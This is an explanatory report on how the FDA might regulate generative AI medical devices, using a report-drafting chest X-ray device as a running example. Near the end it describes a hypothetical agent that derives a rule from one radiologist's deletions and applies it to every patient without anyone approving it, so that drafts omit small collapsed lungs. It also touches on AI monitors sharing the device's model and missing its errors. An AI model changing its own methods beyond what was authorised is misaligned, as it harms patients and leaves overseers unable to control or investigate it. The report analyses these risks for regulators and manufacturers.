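Even with every part pinned, the device may write two different drafts for one film. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

The software then usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities. T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that, for the side of a collapsed lung, the model gives "left" a probability of 0.90 and "right" 0.10 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the ratio between them rises from 9 to 81, so "right" appears in about 1.2% of drafts instead of 10%. At T = 0 the software always picks the most likely token.

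A temperature of zero should therefore give identical drafts, but often it doesn't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) asked one model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a group affects the order in which the servers add numbers, which changes the rounding. When the researchers made the calculation the same for any group size, all 1,000 answers were identical. A manufacturer that runs its own model can make this change, but one that rents a hosted model depends on the supplier to make it.

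The question in that test was about a physicist's life. *HealthBench* (2025), by Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, compares models on medical answers. It scored answers to 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by 262 doctors. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 32%, and its later model o3 scored 60%. The researchers also generated several answers to each conversation and found that the worst of 16 scored well below the average. These were general-purpose models from 2025, not medical devices, but a device whose supplier replaced GPT-4o with o3 would have given its users noticeably different answers, and some could have been worse despite the higher average.

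A test that runs each film once can miss an occasional error. If the device names the wrong side in 10% of its drafts for a particular film, one run has a 10% chance of detecting the problem, five runs have a 41% chance and 20 runs have an 88% chance. Variation between drafts also makes an investigation harder, because a replay may produce a different draft from the one the radiologist saw. The log therefore has to keep the original draft in full.

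### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither guidance nor policy. On the paper's web page, the agency says it is not proposing policy changes or setting out what evidence it will expect. It also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), expects that formal policy could take months or years, as it did after the FDA's 2019 paper on machine learning.

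The FDA suggests assessing risk on a grid with two axes. One is how independently the device acts, with four levels: giving information that doesn't direct anyone to act, directing an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low on the grid, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high. A device that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat is lower than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

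The FDA recognises that outputs range gradually from informing to directing. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The report-drafting device's output would be fairly non-directive if it only described the film. A new prompt that made the device recommend a chest drain would make its output more directive, even though the foundation model had not changed.

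Covington points out that the FDA hasn't specified how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing risk classes for devices. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but warns that sharp boundaries could lead manufacturers to design around a category instead of reducing risk. This concern is reasonable because changing one word in a prompt could move a device across such a boundary.

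### Testing competence before and after release

The FDA is considering a competency assessment, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify, because nobody can test every possible conversation. The manufacturer would test the finished device, not just the foundation model, in two stages.

The first stage, benchmarking, uses standard test cases to examine up to ten elements. These include recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses, and giving consistent answers to reworded questions. For a device that performs multi-step tasks, the manufacturer would also test whether it detects a tool's errors and waits for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

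In the second stage, clinical confirmation, the manufacturer checks the device under realistic conditions. It might use past patients' data, shadow deployment, trained actors, clinicians' judgements of real cases or a prospective study, which the FDA says not every device would need.

The Chamber of Commerce objects to "competency" as a general label and wants tests of the specific tasks a device performs. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) makes the more basic criticism that the FDA doesn't discuss how a manufacturer should specify what a device with open-ended outputs is supposed to do, even though acceptance criteria have to come from that specification. For the report-drafting device, the specification would have to be precise enough to test, such as "names the correct side of every collapsed lung it reports" rather than "writes good reports."

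After release, the manufacturer could repeat the benchmark at intervals and after each change, which the FDA calls re-benchmarking, using the results from before authorisation as the baseline. Because the benchmark tests the whole device, this would work for a change to any of the six parts in the table above. But the FDA recognises that public benchmarks can leak into training data. If the supplier's next model has trained on the test cases, its score may rise without any improvement for patients, so the manufacturer needs private test cases too.

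The agency's other options are monitoring for drift and having independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs. It also asks whether AI "supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, but recognises that someone would have to evaluate them too. If an agent used the same foundation model as the device, one update by the supplier could change both, and the agent might miss the device's new errors.

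Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of options for approving changes. Under the least strict, the manufacturer would only document the change in its quality management system. Under the strictest, it would need the FDA's authorisation first. A PCCP falls between the two. The FDA hasn't proposed which option would apply to which changes.

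### Would master files make suppliers more open?

A device manufacturer may know little about how its supplier trained the foundation model. The FDA is considering voluntary master files, in which the supplier would give the agency confidential information about the model. With the supplier's permission, reviewers could consult the file when a manufacturer applies to sell a device that uses the model. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares the supplier to a company that makes gel capsules for drugs and wants to keep its recipe secret from its customers but not from the regulator.

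A file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results in different patient groups, and the supplier's commitments to announce updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device manufacturer would still have to prove that its device is safe and effective.

Master files would help the FDA more than the manufacturer, because the manufacturer would be responsible for weaknesses described in a file it may not be allowed to read. Innolitics quotes the FDA as acknowledging that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose", and a supplier with millions of other customers may not submit a file. Device manufacturers would have more influence if they chose suppliers partly on whether those suppliers submit one.

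### Can monitoring make up for weaker evidence before sale?

The most consequential question in the discussion paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. The agency received more than 500 comments on the paper, with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Patients, health care providers and device companies all took part, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

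Innolitics, which helps manufacturers obtain clearance, strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before sale examines one version in one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It adds that such studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. The Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers and suppliers of foundation models, wants requirements both before and after sale to rise in proportion to risk. The American Medical Association also calls for oversight based on risk.

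Similar disagreements arose when the FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices generally. Healthcare Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, while device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association wanted the agency to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to address the lack of resources at rural hospitals and those serving poorer patients. That lack of resources matters because monitoring would replace some of the evidence gathered before sale, so a hospital without the staff to monitor would have neither that evidence nor the monitoring.

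The report-drafting device illustrates how many patients the trade could put at risk. Suppose independent clinicians review one draft in ten. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of drafts contain a serious error, they need to review about 300 drafts and find no such error (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). By then the device has written about 3,000 drafts. One hospital with 1,000 films a month would take three months to reach that number and 20 such hospitals would take less than five days, but the same number of patients would be exposed. If the true error rate is 2%, the reviewers will on average find the first serious error after 50 reviews, when the device has already made about ten serious errors. Radiologists will correct some of these before signing.

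The manufacturer could have reviewed 300 drafts from stored films before sale without putting anyone at risk. Monitoring after sale is therefore a poor substitute for tests that can be done beforehand. It is much more useful for finding problems that appear only in use, such as radiologists gradually ceasing to check the drafts. Relying on monitoring in place of some testing before sale makes most sense where a clinician can readily spot an error and the harm is limited, and least sense for a device that acts alone in an emergency.

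Current law may not support the trade either. Lenz thinks some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. She notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. If the FDA does accept it, the authorisation should state how many outputs someone must review, who pays, and which result would take the device off the market.

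### Who answers for a supplier's change?

Groups representing doctors and hospitals told the FDA that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, because the makers are best able to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The argument is strong when a supplier changes the foundation model, since a radiologist has no way to detect the change.

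"The developer" could mean either the company that sells the device or the one that supplies the model. In its discussion of master files, the FDA leaves responsibility with the device manufacturer. This is sensible because only the manufacturer knows the device's medical purpose and can test the finished product. But it is fair only if the manufacturer can find out about a change to the model in time and refuse it.

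The manufacturer's main protection is its contract with the supplier. Hall Render recommends terms on versions, notice of updates, audits, incidents and contingency plans. The manufacturer can also rerun a fixed set of films every night to detect unannounced changes, as Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024. A nightly test finds a change only after it has happened, so a day's drafts, about 33 at the example hospital, might come from an untested model. The device should also stop whenever the supplier reports an unexpected version. The hospital remains responsible for how its staff use the drafts and for changes it makes itself, such as adding a guideline to the library.

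### A supplier retires the model

Suppose the supplier announces on 4 January 2027 that it will switch off on 30 June the model that the report-drafting device uses, model A. The supplier offers model B instead. The manufacturer runs both models with the same prompt on 400 films that show a collapsed lung.

| Serious error in the draft | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the collapsed lung | 12 | 6 |
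| Puts it on the wrong side | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 14 | 15 |

Model B overlooks half as many collapsed lungs, but it names the wrong side more often. If the radiologist doesn't notice, a doctor could put a drain into the healthy side of the chest. A test that checked only whether the draft mentioned a collapsed lung would have missed these wrong-side errors. The manufacturer rewrites the prompt so that the model must first read the side marker on the film. Wrong-side errors fall to two, and the manufacturer then has to confirm the result on new films. All this takes ten weeks, until 15 March.

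The device came to market through the 510(k) route. Replacing the model could significantly affect safety, so by default it needs a new submission. The manufacturer compares three options:

| | Keep model A pinned | Use a PCCP | Make a new submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | The supplier still runs model A, or the contract lets the manufacturer run its own copy | The authorised plan covers replacing the foundation model and changing the prompt, and model B passes every test in it | None |
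| FDA review of model B | None, because the device doesn't use it | None before release, because the FDA reviewed the tests in advance | Full review |
| Earliest date for model B | Not applicable | Soon after 15 March | About 4 August, at the 2025 median of 142 days |
| Main weakness | Only postpones the change unless the manufacturer has a copy | Hard to write for a model that doesn't exist yet | Five weeks without the device |

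A new submission brings the most scrutiny but would leave a five-week gap, during which radiologists would write their own reports. That is slower but safe if the hospital has kept enough staff. A PCCP avoids the gap, but Hall Render notes that changes to generative devices may be difficult to specify fully in advance. A defensible PCCP entry might be "replace the model with a later version from the same supplier, for the same task, and test separately for omissions and wrong-side errors".

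Pinning is useful mainly because it gives the manufacturer time. Testing and review together take about 212 days in this example, so a contract that guarantees a year's notice would make even the slowest option workable. The manufacturer should negotiate that guarantee before building the device, while it can still choose another supplier.

### Agents that revise their own memory or methods

An AI agent is software in which a model plans and carries out a task in several steps, often using other programs. Some agents keep notes on what worked and use them in later tasks, or rewrite their own instructions. These changes alter the agent's behavior but not the model's weights, which would still match the release record.

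Suppose the report-drafting device has such a memory. One radiologist regularly deletes the phrase "possible small collapsed lung", and the device stores a rule not to mention doubtful cases. If it applies the rule for every radiologist, drafts across the hospital will start to omit small collapsed lungs. This has the same effect as continuous learning from one person's habits, and no engineer has approved the change.

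The device can use a note that a patient has had lung surgery like any other part of that patient's history, provided the log records it. If a rule applies to all patients, the manufacturer should treat it as a proposed change, collecting such rules, testing them together and releasing them as a new version. This is somewhat slower, but it gives investigators a fixed version to examine and the hospital an earlier one to restore.

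No authorisation appears to cover a clinical agent that freely revises its own methods. According to Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, the FDA had not authorised any device with continuous learning as of November 2024. No study published since appears to have identified one. The FDA cleared UpDoc, a product that uses a language model, in December 2025, but Innolitics describes it as a narrow function under a clinician's supervision, in which the model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol determines the rest.

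American law also requires the manufacturer to decide whether a change needs a new submission, which it cannot do if an agent rewrites its own rules overnight. A PCCP for automatic updates could in theory set limits, such as allowing the agent to change a draft's layout but not which findings it mentions. In the EU, the AI Act's exception for changes determined in advance would hardly cover a rule that an agent derives from future corrections.

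Many agents will need none of these permissions. According to Hall Render, software that coordinates care, writes clinical notes or contacts patients may fall outside the FDA's authority over devices. A hospital that uses such an agent would have to set its own limits on what the agent may remember and change.
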